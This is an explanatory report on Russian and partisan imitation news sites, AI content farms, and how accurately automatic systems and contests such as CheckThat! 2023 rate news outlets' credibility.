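The best-known clones belong to Doppelganger, a Russian operation that publishes fabricated articles on copies of real news sites. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier copies of American news sites. The US Department of Justice attributes the operation to two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, directed by the presidential administration. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian outlet The Insider, reports that foreign ministry officials and Security Council staff were also among the people behind Doppelganger's European campaign.

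A new wave of imitation sites appeared in October 2026, according to *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) by Alethea, a company that tracks online influence operations. The sites copied the Israeli news site Walla! and two French publications, Le Parisien and Le Point, and carried fabricated articles, some under forged bylines. More than 50 fake accounts on the social network X posted messages, many of them linking to the copies, and over 1,000 other accounts spread those posts, but few real people responded.

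Each copy kept the publication's name and changed the end of its web address. Le Point's copy ended in .foo in 2024 and in .fyi in 2026. A program that looks up the exact address in a list of rated outlets won't find a rating for the copy, while one that recognises only the name "Le Point" will give the copy the original's rating.

Some impersonators don't need a site. They publish video clips with a real broadcaster's logo and graphics, and sometimes a cloned voice of one of its reporters. Outlet ratings can't help with these clips, because they have no domain to look up. NewsGuard counted 906 fake reports that Russian operations published under the names of 163 real outlets between March 2023 and September 2026, according to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026). Euronews was the most frequent victim, with 82. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*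 reports an 850% increase over the last year.

An invented newspaper has no original to compare it with. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American public broadcaster NPR, describes sites of unknown origin that were promoting Democrats in the November 2026 elections to the House of Representatives. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, described itself as covering Kalamazoo and south-west Michigan. All 16 of its stories were about one candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR found ten such sites, each promoting one candidate, within a group of 37 that the security firm VisionHeight had identified. Right-leaning networks also pose as local news.

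When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, about half of the answers (19) cited at least one article from the network. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so it was possible to filter them out, though it isn't clear what Google's systems responded to. Checking the articles for errors might not have been enough, because stories about a candidate's real policies can be accurate even when the site falsely claims to be a local newspaper.

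Machine-written sites are the most numerous. NewsGuard had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and said 300 to 500 new ones were appearing each month. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, gives the same total. At that pace there would be roughly 5,600 to 7,300 by early December. According to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, a site counts as a content farm if much of its content is machine-written, it doesn't disclose this, and its layout suggests people wrote the articles. Detection software finds the candidates, and NewsGuard's analysts remove the false positives.

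Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports a separate count of more than 15,000 French sites, about five times NewsGuard's total. The two counts probably use different definitions and amounts of human checking, so neither is a reliable total. Both are far more sites than human raters can review in detail. NewsGuard has rated fewer than 400 sources a month since 2018.

### Design and writing style

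A professional design costs little, since anyone can buy a template. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* scored outlets' design on their headings, fonts, white space and balance of images and text. A decision tree then used this score and ten other features to predict MBFC's credibility rating. The share of factual articles accounted for 57% of the features' total contribution, the share of articles free of propaganda for 29%, and the design score for none.

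A contribution of zero means that the tree never used the design score to separate outlets. Design might still carry some information, because a tree ignores a feature that only repeats information from another, and this was a small tree trained on 300 outlets. But the design score added nothing once the system had checked what the articles claimed. For a clone, a design score would be misleading, because operators can copy the original's page layout and the copy would score about as well as the newspaper.

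Language models have also made the style of credible news easy to copy. An imitator used to need people who could write like reporters, or had to reprint other outlets' stories. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes two studies in which the search-marketing company Graphite ran AI detectors on samples of English-language articles. The detectors judged 52% to be mostly machine-written in the first study and 50% in the second, from early 2026. Detectors make mistakes, and UTS warns that the second figure may be too low. If the true share is close to half, machine authorship is weak evidence that a site is an imitation, because many legitimate publishers must be using the same tools.

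### How people judge unfamiliar sites

People rely too much on appearance. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates, and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared two pages about bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites looked professional. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's page more reliable, compared with half of the historians and a fifth of the students.

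The historians and students tended to stay on the page and judge it by its logo, address, layout and references, all of which the site's owner controls. The fact-checkers left almost at once, opened new browser tabs and looked up what other people had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, and it was both quicker and more accurate.

With only ten fact-checkers, the percentages are rough. Fact-checkers also differ from students in experience and general knowledge, so the comparison can't show that the technique alone caused the difference. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, provides better evidence from a teaching experiment with 499 high-school students in one American school district. Students whose classes had six lessons on checking online sources improved more at judging websites than the other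 students did.

Searching the web doesn't always help people spot false news. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Kevin Aslett and colleagues ran five experiments in which people searched the web while judging recent news articles. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles, mainly when their search results came from low-quality sources.

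The two findings are compatible because searching for a story is different from searching for its publisher. A search for a false headline may return only other sites repeating it, while a search for the publisher's name may return an encyclopedia entry or a critical investigation. Searching for the publisher works well against a clone, since a search for "Le Point" leads to the real magazine's site. It works less well against a newly invented newspaper. Before NPR's report, a search for the Kalamazoo Beacon might have found little except the Beacon itself, and the same would be true of a real newspaper that opened last month.

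### Web address, domain age and hosting

Some evidence about a site isn't visible on the page, such as the date its domain was registered, the company that hosts it and, for most sites, a certificate, which is a file that lets browsers encrypt the connection. In *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) proposed using this evidence to find disinformation sites before they publish anything.

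The researchers computed 33 features for 551 disinformation sites, 553 authentic news sites and 555 sites that weren't news. Some features described the domain, such as its length, age and registrar (the company that sold it), and others described the site's certificate and hosting. Disinformation sites more often used cheap registrars and mass-market hosts, while established publishers more often used companies that serve businesses. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

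The random forest reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95. AUC is the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen disinformation site higher than a randomly chosen site of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1.

Hounsel and colleagues then ran the program for five days on 1.3 million websites as they appeared in domain registrations, certificate logs and social media posts. They checked 100 of the sites it labelled disinformation, and only five were disinformation. Two of the sites they found had not been reported before, so the program could still help someone willing to check many false alarms.

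Much of the drop comes from how rare disinformation sites are, so false alarms outnumber correct warnings. If one site in 1,000 is a disinformation site, and a program catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of other sites, fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct.

Hounsel and colleagues suggest two further causes. The training examples were getting old, and the program may have learned to tell live sites from dead ones. All the news sites were online, but only about a third of the disinformation sites were, so the researchers had to reconstruct the rest from archives. An expired certificate, for example, may only show that someone has abandoned the site.

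Two years later, Papadopoulos and Markatos (2022) tested a broader set of features in *FNDaaS* on 637 news sites that MBFC labelled fake and 1,183 that it labelled real. They started with 187 features, including page size, loading times and the history of the site's domain and network address, and kept the best 35.

| | Hounsel and colleagues | Papadopoulos and Markatos |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the original data | 0.95 | 0.967 |
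| Features used | 33 | 35 of 187 |
| New sites the program flagged and the researchers checked | 100 | 19 |
| Flagged sites that were fake | 5 | 14 |

The second study's test on new sites was much easier, because all 100 candidates were news sites that MBFC had just labelled. The paper summarises the result as 77–92% accuracy, but that figure excludes the 50 sites that the program had labelled real with medium confidence.

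The data for one of the main features, domain age, also looks faulty. Papadopoulos and Markatos report that the median fake site's domain was zero days old, compared with 6,197 days (17 years) for real sites. Yet the median fake site had used its current network address for 815 days, which is impossible for a new domain. The zeros probably stand for missing records. If records were missing mainly for fake sites, the program may have learned to identify fake sites by that absence.

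The classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 82% without the eight features about domain and network history. Always answering "real" would be 65% accurate. The remaining features mostly describe how a page is built and how fast it loads, and real sites had pages about twice as large. Page size mostly separates well-funded publishers from small ones and wouldn't separate a newspaper from an exact copy, so the size difference is consistent with the finding that design contributed nothing.

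#### Why these results may have aged

The disinformation sites in the 2020 study came from lists that journalists and fact-checkers compiled around the 2016 American election, and 76% had already gone offline or changed their purpose. Chalkiadakis, Kornilakis and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in archived pages in *The Rise and Fall of Fake News sites*. Activity on the fake sites they studied rose in 2016 and 2017 and then collapsed, and the median site published news for only two years. Neither study includes the mass-produced AI sites that NewsGuard now counts.

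Some features have also become less informative. Whether the registration record hid the owner's name was the ninth most useful feature in 2020. But many registrars have hidden names by default since European data-protection law took effect in 2018, so an anonymous record is no longer unusual. The most useful feature was whether the address contained a word like "herald" or "tribune". This helps separate news sites from other sites, but imitation sites choose such names because real newspapers have them.

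Domain age has held up better, but age checks can be evaded. Hounsel and colleagues argued that an operator could do so only by planning far ahead or buying an established domain. Doppelganger's operators planned ahead, registering the Le Parisien and Le Point copies seven seconds apart on 12 May 2025 and the Walla! copy 90 minutes later, then waiting 17 months to use them. A rule that flags domains less than a year old would have missed all three. Comparing each site's age with that of the newspaper it copied would have worked, because the copies were still far younger. The close registration times were an even better clue, but they point to a common owner only after someone has connected the sites.

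Hosting abroad is a weaker clue. *Finding Fake News Websites in the Wild* (Araujo, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) summarises a Brazilian study in which fake sites were newer, ran for shorter periods and were more often hosted abroad. Hounsel and colleagues found that location did not help, because most sites of every kind in their data were in the United States. Newsrooms in exile also have good reason to host their sites abroad.

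### Links to and from imitation sites

A forward score rates an outlet by the sites it links to, so an operator can easily raise it by adding links to credible sites. Some operators don't do this. *NewsCompare* (Pop and Popa, 2019) examined four Romanian sites whose Facebook pages the company had removed for deceptive coordination. The sites' few outbound links led only to Google, Facebook and WordPress, and their articles were short and cited no sources, even for supposed quotations. These were useful warning signs, but an operator could quickly remove them.

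Inbound links are harder to produce. Pop and Popa started a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, at Romania's most popular news sites. After about 96,000 addresses, it had found no links to any of the four sites, so the researchers added those sites to the data by hand. The crawl was small, and the researchers didn't check how many honest small outlets it also missed.

Chalkiadakis and colleagues compared 283 fake news sites with 283 real ones. The median fake site had links from 307 other sites, and the median real one from 41,300. They attribute the gap to a lack of trust in fake sites, but they took their real sites from the top of a popularity ranking, and those sites had about 26 times as many visits. The study didn't compare fake sites with honest outlets of similar size, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from quality.

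Crawlers may also miss the fake pages. Investigators of earlier Doppelganger waves reported that the front page of a cloned domain typically showed an error or nothing, and that search engines had usually not indexed it. Readers could reach an article only through its full address, normally from a social media post, so a crawler that started at the front page would have found no articles.

Doppelganger changed its concealment methods in 2026. Google had already indexed fabricated articles from the October wave, so being indexed doesn't show that a site is genuine. The links on X led through a throwaway domain, a cloaking page (which can send some visitors to the article and others elsewhere) and a redirect server, so an automated checker that followed one might not see what a reader saw.

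If links are missing, a rater can start from the people who share a site. Araujo and colleagues start with one article that fact-checkers have found false and collect the Twitter accounts that shared it. They then list the other news sites those accounts shared and rank them by h-index, a measure borrowed from academic publishing. A site scores 4 if four of its articles each had at least four shares from these accounts. Someone then picks a new suspicious article from the top-ranked sites and repeats the process.

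Searching the sharing histories of people who share fake news can find a site that no outlet has ever linked to, and this method found many previously unknown fake sites in Brazil. These people also share honest news, so someone still has to check each candidate. The method would struggle with Doppelganger's amplifier accounts, most of which were only days old and had no sharing history to search.

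### New outlets without a record

A new site has no reputation, and most of the signals above distinguish poorly funded sites from well-established ones. The table shows two hypothetical month-old sites.

| Evidence | Honest local newspaper | Invented local newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Links from rated outlets | None | None |
| Links to other sites | Council, police, national news | Whatever the operator adds |
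| Domain age | One month | One month, or more if the operator planned ahead |
| Design and hosting | Template on a cheap host | Template on a cheap host |
| Human rating | None | None |
| Editor whom a caller can reach | Yes | Usually not |

A new site that imitates credible news and a new honest newspaper look the same in a citation network, because no other sites link to them. A backward score, which judges an outlet by who links to it, gives both zero. A system that rates every zero as "low" is therefore guessing. If 150 of 200 unlinked new sites were content farms, calling all 200 "low" would be 75% accurate but wrong about every honest newspaper among them.

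That mistake can also sustain itself. A newspaper with a low rating may lose advertising and disappear from chatbots' answers, so fewer reporters find it and link to it, and its rating has little chance to improve. An "unknown" rating is better because it matches the evidence and shows human raters where to look.

An "unknown" rating can also mislead readers, who may take it as a sign that nothing is wrong. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found a related problem in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). When they put warnings on some false headlines, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. A tool should therefore show "not yet rated" instead of leaving a blank. A chatbot could also refuse to rely on an unrated site as its only source. That rule would have kept the Kalamazoo Beacon from being the only source for an answer about the site's own candidate.

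The recency-weighted system analyzes the articles themselves, which can settle some cases, but it has little to check a local story against when no other outlet has covered it. For an invented newspaper, checking whether it covers anything besides one candidate and whether the people it names exist would help more. A rater can do both in an hour, without waiting for links to accumulate.

### Bought links and deceived journalists

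Imitators can also acquire inbound links, most simply by buying a domain that already has them. Oregon Public Broadcasting reported in 2024 that after the Ashland Daily Tidings, an Oregon newspaper, closed, strangers took over its web address and filled it with stories that appeared to be machine-written, some under the names of real journalists. A site like that keeps the old newspaper's domain age and many of its inbound links, so both signals reflect the closed newspaper rather than the site that replaced it.

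Operators can also trick reporters into citing them. In 2018 the Chronicle of Higher Education revealed that Drew Cloud, a supposed expert on student debt whom several major American outlets had quoted, didn't exist. A company in the student-loan business had invented him to front a news site. Each article that named him or his site as a source contained a genuine citation from a reputable outlet.

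Copies of real news sites can fool journalists. *Burned After Reading* (2019), a report by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes an Iran-aligned network that published false stories on such copies. In 2017 Reuters repeated one of the stories, which claimed that six Arab countries had asked FIFA to take the 2022 World Cup away from Qatar. Reuters later withdrew its report, but other outlets had already picked the story up.

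Bought links from junk sites are easier to handle. Thousands of links from worthless blogs can raise a site's PageRank score, but they add nothing to its TrustRank or backward score if no reliable outlet cites the blogs. Counting only links within news articles also removes most of this spam.

Those defences fail when a reliable outlet links to a hoax site by mistake. Suppose the outlet has published 10,000 links, and one of them leads to a hoax site. With a discount of 0.15, the hoax site's backward score rises by 0.15 × 0.0001 = 0.000015. If no unreliable outlet links to the hoax site, even this tiny increase is enough for a rule that treats every score above zero as reliable to classify the site as reliable.

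A safer rule would rate a site only if several reliable outlets with different owners had linked to it over some months, and would otherwise label it "unknown". It would ignore links from reports that their publishers have withdrawn, and discard a domain's old links and rating when the site changes hands. Hidden registration records can make a sale hard to detect, but a sudden change in what the site publishes, or a long gap followed by a relaunch, is often easier to see.

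The link formulas count links from critics as endorsements too, so these links need separate treatment. Software could analyze the sentence around each link and discard hostile links, though it would sometimes misclassify them. Publishers can avoid the problem by naming a fake site without linking to it.

All of these rules also slow down honest newcomers. A small-town newspaper might need years to collect links from, say, five reliable outlets with different owners, and some good newspapers never will. Human raters would still have to review those newspapers individually.

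## How accurate are the automatic ratings?

For each of the main systems, the table gives its accuracy and the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. The last column shows performance on the least reliable outlets, either as an F1 score or as the share of them that the system found. Dashes mark missing figures. "DCEF" is the system that has a language model compare articles with web search results.

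| System | Evidence | Outlets tested | Classes | Constant answer | Accuracy | Low class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baly and colleagues, 2018 | Articles, Wikipedia, Twitter, web address, traffic | 1,066 | 3 | 50.8% | 65.5% | – |
| *GREENER* | Audiences, articles, Wikipedia, social media | 864 | 3 | – | 74.3% | – |
| *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite*, smaller set | Articles, Wikipedia, three networks | 45 | 3 | 59.2% | 86.6% | – |
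| The same study, larger set | Articles, Wikipedia | About 250 | 5 | 52.8% | 75.6% | – |
| DCEF, recent articles only | Articles checked by web search | 60 | 3 | – | 92% | – |
| Burdisso and colleagues, investment method | Links | 2,117 | 2 (mixed counted as unreliable) | 77.0% | 83.3% | F1 of 61.7 |
| *Mapping the Media Landscape* | Links | At most 2,529 | 2 (mixed left out) | At least 95% | 98.1% | F1 of 77.0 |
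| *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* | Sharing on Telegram, article text | 1,222 | 3 | 44.9% | 63% | Found 59% |
| Loru and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Homepage text | 2,286 | 2 | 52.0% | 76–82% | Found 85–97% |

The table leaves out Kondrup and colleagues, who predict a score for news sites instead of a class. Their average error is 0.107, compared with 0.167 for guessing the same score every time. Their 85% accuracy on two classes mostly reflects phishing data.

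Accuracy alone is a misleading way to rank these systems. The most accurate one, at 98.1%, scores about three percentage points higher than always guessing the most common class. The least accurate, at 63%, scores 18 points higher than that baseline, because its test had three classes and none contained half of the outlets.

Automatic ratings are less accurate for outlets of low or mixed reliability. In the three tests by Burdisso and colleagues, the investment method's F1 was between 89 and 97 for reliable outlets and between 56 and 65 for unreliable ones. They suggest this is because there were few unreliable examples to learn from and because "mixed" is a vague category. Their results support the second reason more. Excluding the mixed outlets cut the unreliable share of the test from 23% to 9%, which should have made the class harder to predict, yet its F1 rose from 61.7 to 65.4. GPT-4o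 mini found far more of the unreliable outlets than any other system in the table, but it also flagged about a third of the reliable ones as unreliable.

Few of the rows can be compared directly, because the systems rated different outlets. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* lists the 84.2% accuracy of Manzoor and colleagues' method beside its own results, as if they all came from one test. It reports that the benchmark has 859 outlets, of which it used 475 because many of the others lacked usable articles or Wikipedia pages.

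Low-rated outlets drop out this way more often than others. They made up 24% of the 2018 collection from which the benchmark comes, 13% of the 475, and 5% of the 400 that Burdisso and colleagues could place in their citation network. The share of mixed outlets hardly changed (25%, 25% and 21%). Low-rated sites are more likely to close, block crawlers or never enter the archives, so later studies of the same collection have tested fewer and fewer of the outlets that matter most.

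### What a sound test needs

A test should estimate how well a system will rate outlets it has never seen, so the test outlets must be absent from the training data. Otherwise, a classifier can learn to recognise an outlet and repeat its label. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* also keeps articles about the same event from appearing in both the training and test sets. To discourage a model from recognising outlets, Nakov, Sencar and colleagues describe penalising it during training whenever its internal representation of an article reveals the publisher.

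Sites with the same owner should all go in either the training set or the test set. Metric Media's 338 local news sites largely repeat the same text. A random 80/20 split would put about 270 of them in the training set and 68 in the test set, and a program that had memorised the shared text could rate all 68 correctly just by recognising one company. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* balanced the classes when it split its sites but does not describe grouping them by owner.

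Measured accuracy also depends on when the labels and evidence were collected. The labels used for training should exist before the system makes its prediction, and the ratings used for scoring should come afterwards. Burdisso and colleagues paired labels published in 2018 with links from 2019 to 2022, so an outlet that changed in between counts as an error even if the program judged it correctly. If newsrooms stop linking to a site because a rater has marked it low, a program that reads those later links is partly detecting the rating. In *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite*, the audience data are older than the ratings. It pairs 2025 ratings with data from Alexa, a service that closed in May 2022, so outlets launched since then cannot appear in that data.

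The test should include small and new outlets, or at least count those that the system couldn't rate. Kondrup and colleagues discarded domains with fewer than three connections, reasoning that people seldom need them when searching for information. That is reasonable for most of the web, but it also excludes new newspapers.

Counting the outlets a method leaves unrated can greatly lower its measured accuracy. The investment method was 83.3% accurate on 2,117 outlets, or about 1,763 correct labels. The full list held 5,332 outlets, so the method correctly rated about a third of them. Based on the published scores, it identified about 285 of the full list's 2,886 unreliable and mixed outlets, or one in ten. That figure is too harsh on the method because some of the unrated sites had closed and no longer need a rating. But a study that reports only the 83.3% leaves out how often the method gives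 no rating.

Finally, someone other than the system's designers should hold the correct ratings for the test outlets, because researchers who can see test results while they adjust their system will tend to keep whichever settings happen to suit those outlets.

### A blind test: CheckThat! 2023

CheckThat! is a series of automatic fact-checking contests at CLEF, a European conference on evaluating search and language software. *Overview of the CLEF-2023 CheckThat! Lab Task 4 on Factuality of Reporting* (Nakov, Alam and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest on rating whole outlets. The organisers collected 1,189 outlets with MBFC labels and about 10,000 of their articles. Teams received 947 outlets for training and 120 for choosing settings. They did not see the labels of the other 122 (72 high, 31 mixed and 19 low).

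According to the contest's official page, CheckThat! Lab's *Task 4*, teams could upload up to 200 files a day, but only the last one counted, and the organisers kept all results private until submissions closed. Teams therefore could not use their scores to improve their entries.

The organisers ranked the five entries by mean absolute error, the average number of classes between the prediction and MBFC's label. Multiplying this error by 122 gives the total number of classes by which an entry was off. The row for always answering "high" is calculated from the class sizes, not taken from the contest.

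| Entry | Method | Mean absolute error | Total classes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUCPLUS | Four language models that vote | 0.295 | 36 |
| NLPIR-UNED | – | 0.344 | 42 |
| Accenture | Language model with extra training articles | 0.467 | 57 |
| UBCS | Writing-style cues and decision trees | 0.541 | 66 |
| Always "high" | | 0.566 | 69 |
| Awakened | – | 0.705 | 86 |
| Organisers' baseline | | 0.943 | 115 |

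Nakov, Alam and colleagues write that every team beat the baseline "by a margin", but the baseline was very weak. They describe it in their overview as a word-count classifier, although it is listed as random on the contest page. Random is much more likely, because guessing would score about 0.92 on these outlets, and the word-count classifier had scored 0.392 on the 120 outlets used to choose settings. Always answering "high" is a fairer baseline, and the fourth team barely beat it while the fifth did worse.

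The winner's accuracy isn't public, but its error implies that the accuracy was between 70% and 85%. Of the 122 ratings, 36 were wrong if every mistake was off by one class, and 18 were wrong if every mistake was off by two.

In *CUCPLUS at CheckThat! 2023*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2023) describe the winning system, which combined four versions of RoBERTa, the language model that Zhou and colleagues had tested on unseen outlets. Two versions read only an outlet's headlines, and two read headlines with excerpts from the articles. Each could read at most 512 words or word fragments per outlet, about a page of text. No excerpt did better than the headlines alone (0.402). Most of the winning margin came from combining the four versions by vote, which suggests that their errors differed.

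The result may not have been fully blind. In the comparisons that Li and colleagues publish to justify their choice of models, almost every error is a whole number divided by 122, the size of the hidden test set. Only one of these figures, 0.475, would also fit the 120 outlets they were supposed to use to choose models. They may have repeated the comparisons after the contest, when the answers were available. But if they used these figures to choose the four models, the error of 0.295 is too optimistic.

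Only Accenture's entry has published results for each class, in *Accenture at CheckThat! 2023* (Tran, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023). Because there were few low- and mixed-factuality articles, the team translated such articles into other languages and back to produce reworded copies for training.

| MBFC label | Outlets | Rated correctly | Share found | Correct when the system gave this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
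| High | 72 | 51 | 71% | 75% |
| Mixed | 31 | 16 | 52% | 36% |
| Low | 19 | 5 | 26% | 50% |

The system rated 72 outlets correctly, the same number as always answering "high" would have. Its mean absolute error was lower because only seven of its 50 mistakes were off by two classes, compared with 19 for the constant answer. But it gave lower ratings to 21 of the 72 outlets that MBFC rates high. An advertiser who bought space only on outlets the system rated high would have missed those 21 and still paid to appear on 17 of the 50 that MBFC rates mixed or low.

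The contest hid the labels but not the outlets' names, and MBFC's ratings are public, so an entrant could have looked them up. Nothing suggests that anyone did. Today's language models may reproduce the ratings from their training data, so a contest now would need outlets whose ratings were not yet published. *Mapping the Media Landscape* also reports beating CheckThat! entries, but in the separate contest on political slant.

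### How much can 45 outlets show?

The highest accuracy on the smaller set in *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* is 86.6%, from a program that learns for each outlet how much weight to give each kind of evidence. That figure fits 39 correct answers out of 45. If the researchers had drawn a different 45 outlets of the same kind, the score would have been different, and a confidence interval estimates by how much. Wilson's formula for the interval works well with small samples:

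centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of outlets, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 39/45 = 0.867 and n = 45, the centre is 0.838 and the margin is 0.100, so the interval for the system's true accuracy runs from about 74% to 94%.

The second-best method in the same study rated 38 outlets correctly, with an interval of 71% to 92%. The best method got only one more right, which is too small a difference to justify preferring either.

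The estimate is even rougher for low-factuality outlets. The planned test set of 49 included only eight of them. If a program found six of the eight, its true detection rate could be anywhere between 41% and 93%. Accenture's system found 5 of 19, which gives an interval of 12% to 49%. It's safe to say that the system misses more than half of such outlets, but the sample is too small to support a much more precise claim.

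A test needs about 500 outlets to bring the margin of error on an accuracy of 87% down to three points. The researchers had 475 and could have tested on all of them by dividing them into five parts and using each part in turn as the test set, though this would have required training each system five times. A confidence interval also accounts only for chance in which outlets were sampled, not for mistaken labels, tuning on the test outlets, or outlets that dropped out beforehand.

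### How many of the warnings are right?

As GPT-4o mini's error rates showed, most of a detector's warnings can be false when few outlets have low factuality. For example, if a detector catches 80% of low-factuality outlets and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, then among 1,000 outlets it would be expected to give more false warnings than correct ones whenever fewer than 59 have low factuality.

| Low outlets among the 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
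|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. In general, if s is the share of low outlets in the pool:

share of flags that are right = 0.80 × s ÷ (0.80 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s))

If only 2% of outlets had low factuality, the detector would have to cut the share of other outlets it wrongly flags from 5% to about 0.9% for 64% of its flags to be correct.

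Which row applies depends on where the detector is used. MBFC rates about 13% of its outlets low or very low, but that pool includes sites that readers submitted because they looked suspicious. Low-rated outlets are probably much rarer in a large advertiser's usual list. They may be very common among news sites registered last month, given how many content farms NewsGuard finds. The same program could therefore be useful for screening new sites but a nuisance on established ones. A published accuracy figure is little help in deciding whether to use a detector unless the study also gives the rate of wrong flags and the mix of outlets it tested.

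### Does an outlet's rating predict its articles?

All the accuracies so far measure how often one outlet-level label matches another, but readers mostly want to know whether the article in front of them is true. Finding out how well outlet labels predict that requires checking individual articles from outlets of different quality.

BuzzFeed journalists checked 1,627 articles from nine outlets over seven weekdays in September 2016. Three outlets were mainstream, three were strongly partisan on the left and three on the right.

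| Outlets | Articles | Mostly true | Mixture of true and false | Mostly false | No factual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 826 | 98% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Left-wing | 256 | 71% | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| Right-wing | 545 | 51% | 28% | 13% | 8% |

The type of outlet made a large difference. The journalists rated none of the 826 mainstream articles mostly false, compared with 72 of the 545 articles from right-wing sites. Even on the right-wing sites, an article was almost four times as likely to be mostly true as mostly false. A warning on all 545 articles would have been justified in 41% of cases, counting articles that mixed true and false content as well as those that were mostly false.

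The study is old and small, and it covers a few days of an election campaign. BuzzFeed also grouped the outlets by politics and style rather than by factuality rating, so the figures are only indirect evidence of how well a "low" label would predict an article's accuracy.

Tran and colleagues also describe an unreliable site in the contest data, dcclothesline. One of its articles called the COVID-19 vaccine a "genocide", while another accurately reported, in slanted language, that the American politician Rashida Tlaib had spread a false claim about a child's death. DCEF's tests support an overall link between an outlet's credibility and the accuracy of its articles, since the share of factual articles was the best predictor of an outlet's MBFC credibility rating, though a language model judged which articles were factual.

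The rating can therefore serve as the prior that Baly and colleagues described. Suppose a program finds wording or missing sources in an article that are five times as common in false articles as in others. Multiplying the odds by five turns a 13% chance that the article is false into 43%. If the article came from an outlet where only 0.4% of articles are false, the chance rises to about 2%. The same evidence justifies checking the first article but raises hardly any concern about the second. A system that relies heavily on the outlet's rating will therefore almost never catch the rare false story in a good newspaper.

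The study described earlier is still missing. In it, checkers would assess random articles from many rated outlets without knowing the publisher. It would also show whether outlets rated "high" and "mostly factual" differ in their errors.

### How quickly do ratings go out of date?

Raters may revise a rating when they review an outlet again, and outlets also change between reviews. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* cites a review of NewsGuard's ratings that recommends using the full score instead of two classes, partly because scores are more stable over time. For example, an outlet whose score falls from 62 to 58 has barely changed, but under a cut-off of 60 it moves from "reliable" to "unreliable", which a classifier trained on the two classes would treat as a complete reversal.

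The same review found NewsGuard's ratings fairly stable since 2022, which is reassuring for anyone using a list that is a year or two old. It is weaker evidence that the outlets themselves were stable, because a rating also stays the same when no analyst has revisited it. MBFC sets no interval for reviews.

Old labels limit how accurate a system can appear. Suppose 3% of outlets change class each year. After four years, about 11% of the labels would be wrong, and a program that judged every outlet perfectly would score about 89%. The real rate is unknown and probably differs by type of outlet. National newspapers change slowly, while a site whose domain has been sold can change suddenly.

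The web data that software uses to rate publishers also goes out of date. Kondrup and colleagues found that only 49% of all the domains in three consecutive months of web data appeared in every month, partly because the archive doesn't visit the same pages each time. Their link-only model was useless after one month, while models that also used the text lost little performance. A sensible operator would retest a system on newly rated outlets every few months and record the date of every rating. A better test of whether a system detects change would check whether its predictions also changed for outlets that raters had upgraded or downgraded. None of the studies in the opening table did this.

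### Which mistake costs more?

A system can miss a bad outlet or wrongly flag an honest one, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* argues that missed cases matter most, because a fake that passes as genuine spreads further and damages trust in the system. That is a fair argument for a tool that alerts researchers, but a much weaker one for a tool that takes away an outlet's income or readers. A small newspaper bears all the harm of a wrong flag, while the harm of a missed fake is spread across its readers, who may see a correction elsewhere.

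The balance can be made explicit. Let p be the probability that an outlet is bad. Flagging it is worthwhile on average if:

p > cost of a wrong flag ÷ (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

If missing a bad publisher is four times as harmful as wrongly flagging a good one, the system should flag any publisher with more than a 20% chance of being bad. If the harms are reversed, the threshold should be 80%. No single threshold suits every use, so a company that sells one set of labels to browsers, advertisers and chatbots has made this choice for its customers.

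Burdisso and colleagues tested their investment method on the 400 outlets from the 2018 collection. Used alone, it caught about 41 of the 106 unreliable and mixed outlets and flagged no reliable ones. They then counted an outlet as reliable only if the 2018 classifier also rated it reliable. The published scores imply that this stricter rule caught about 72 of the 106 but also flagged about 37 of the 294 reliable outlets. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.3%, while macro-F1 rose from 72.8 to 77.5, so which version is better depends on the measure. Because the stricter rule catches about 31 more unreliable or mixed outlets but wrongly flags about 37 reliable ones, it is worth adopting only if a miss is at least 1.2 times as bad as a wrong flag.

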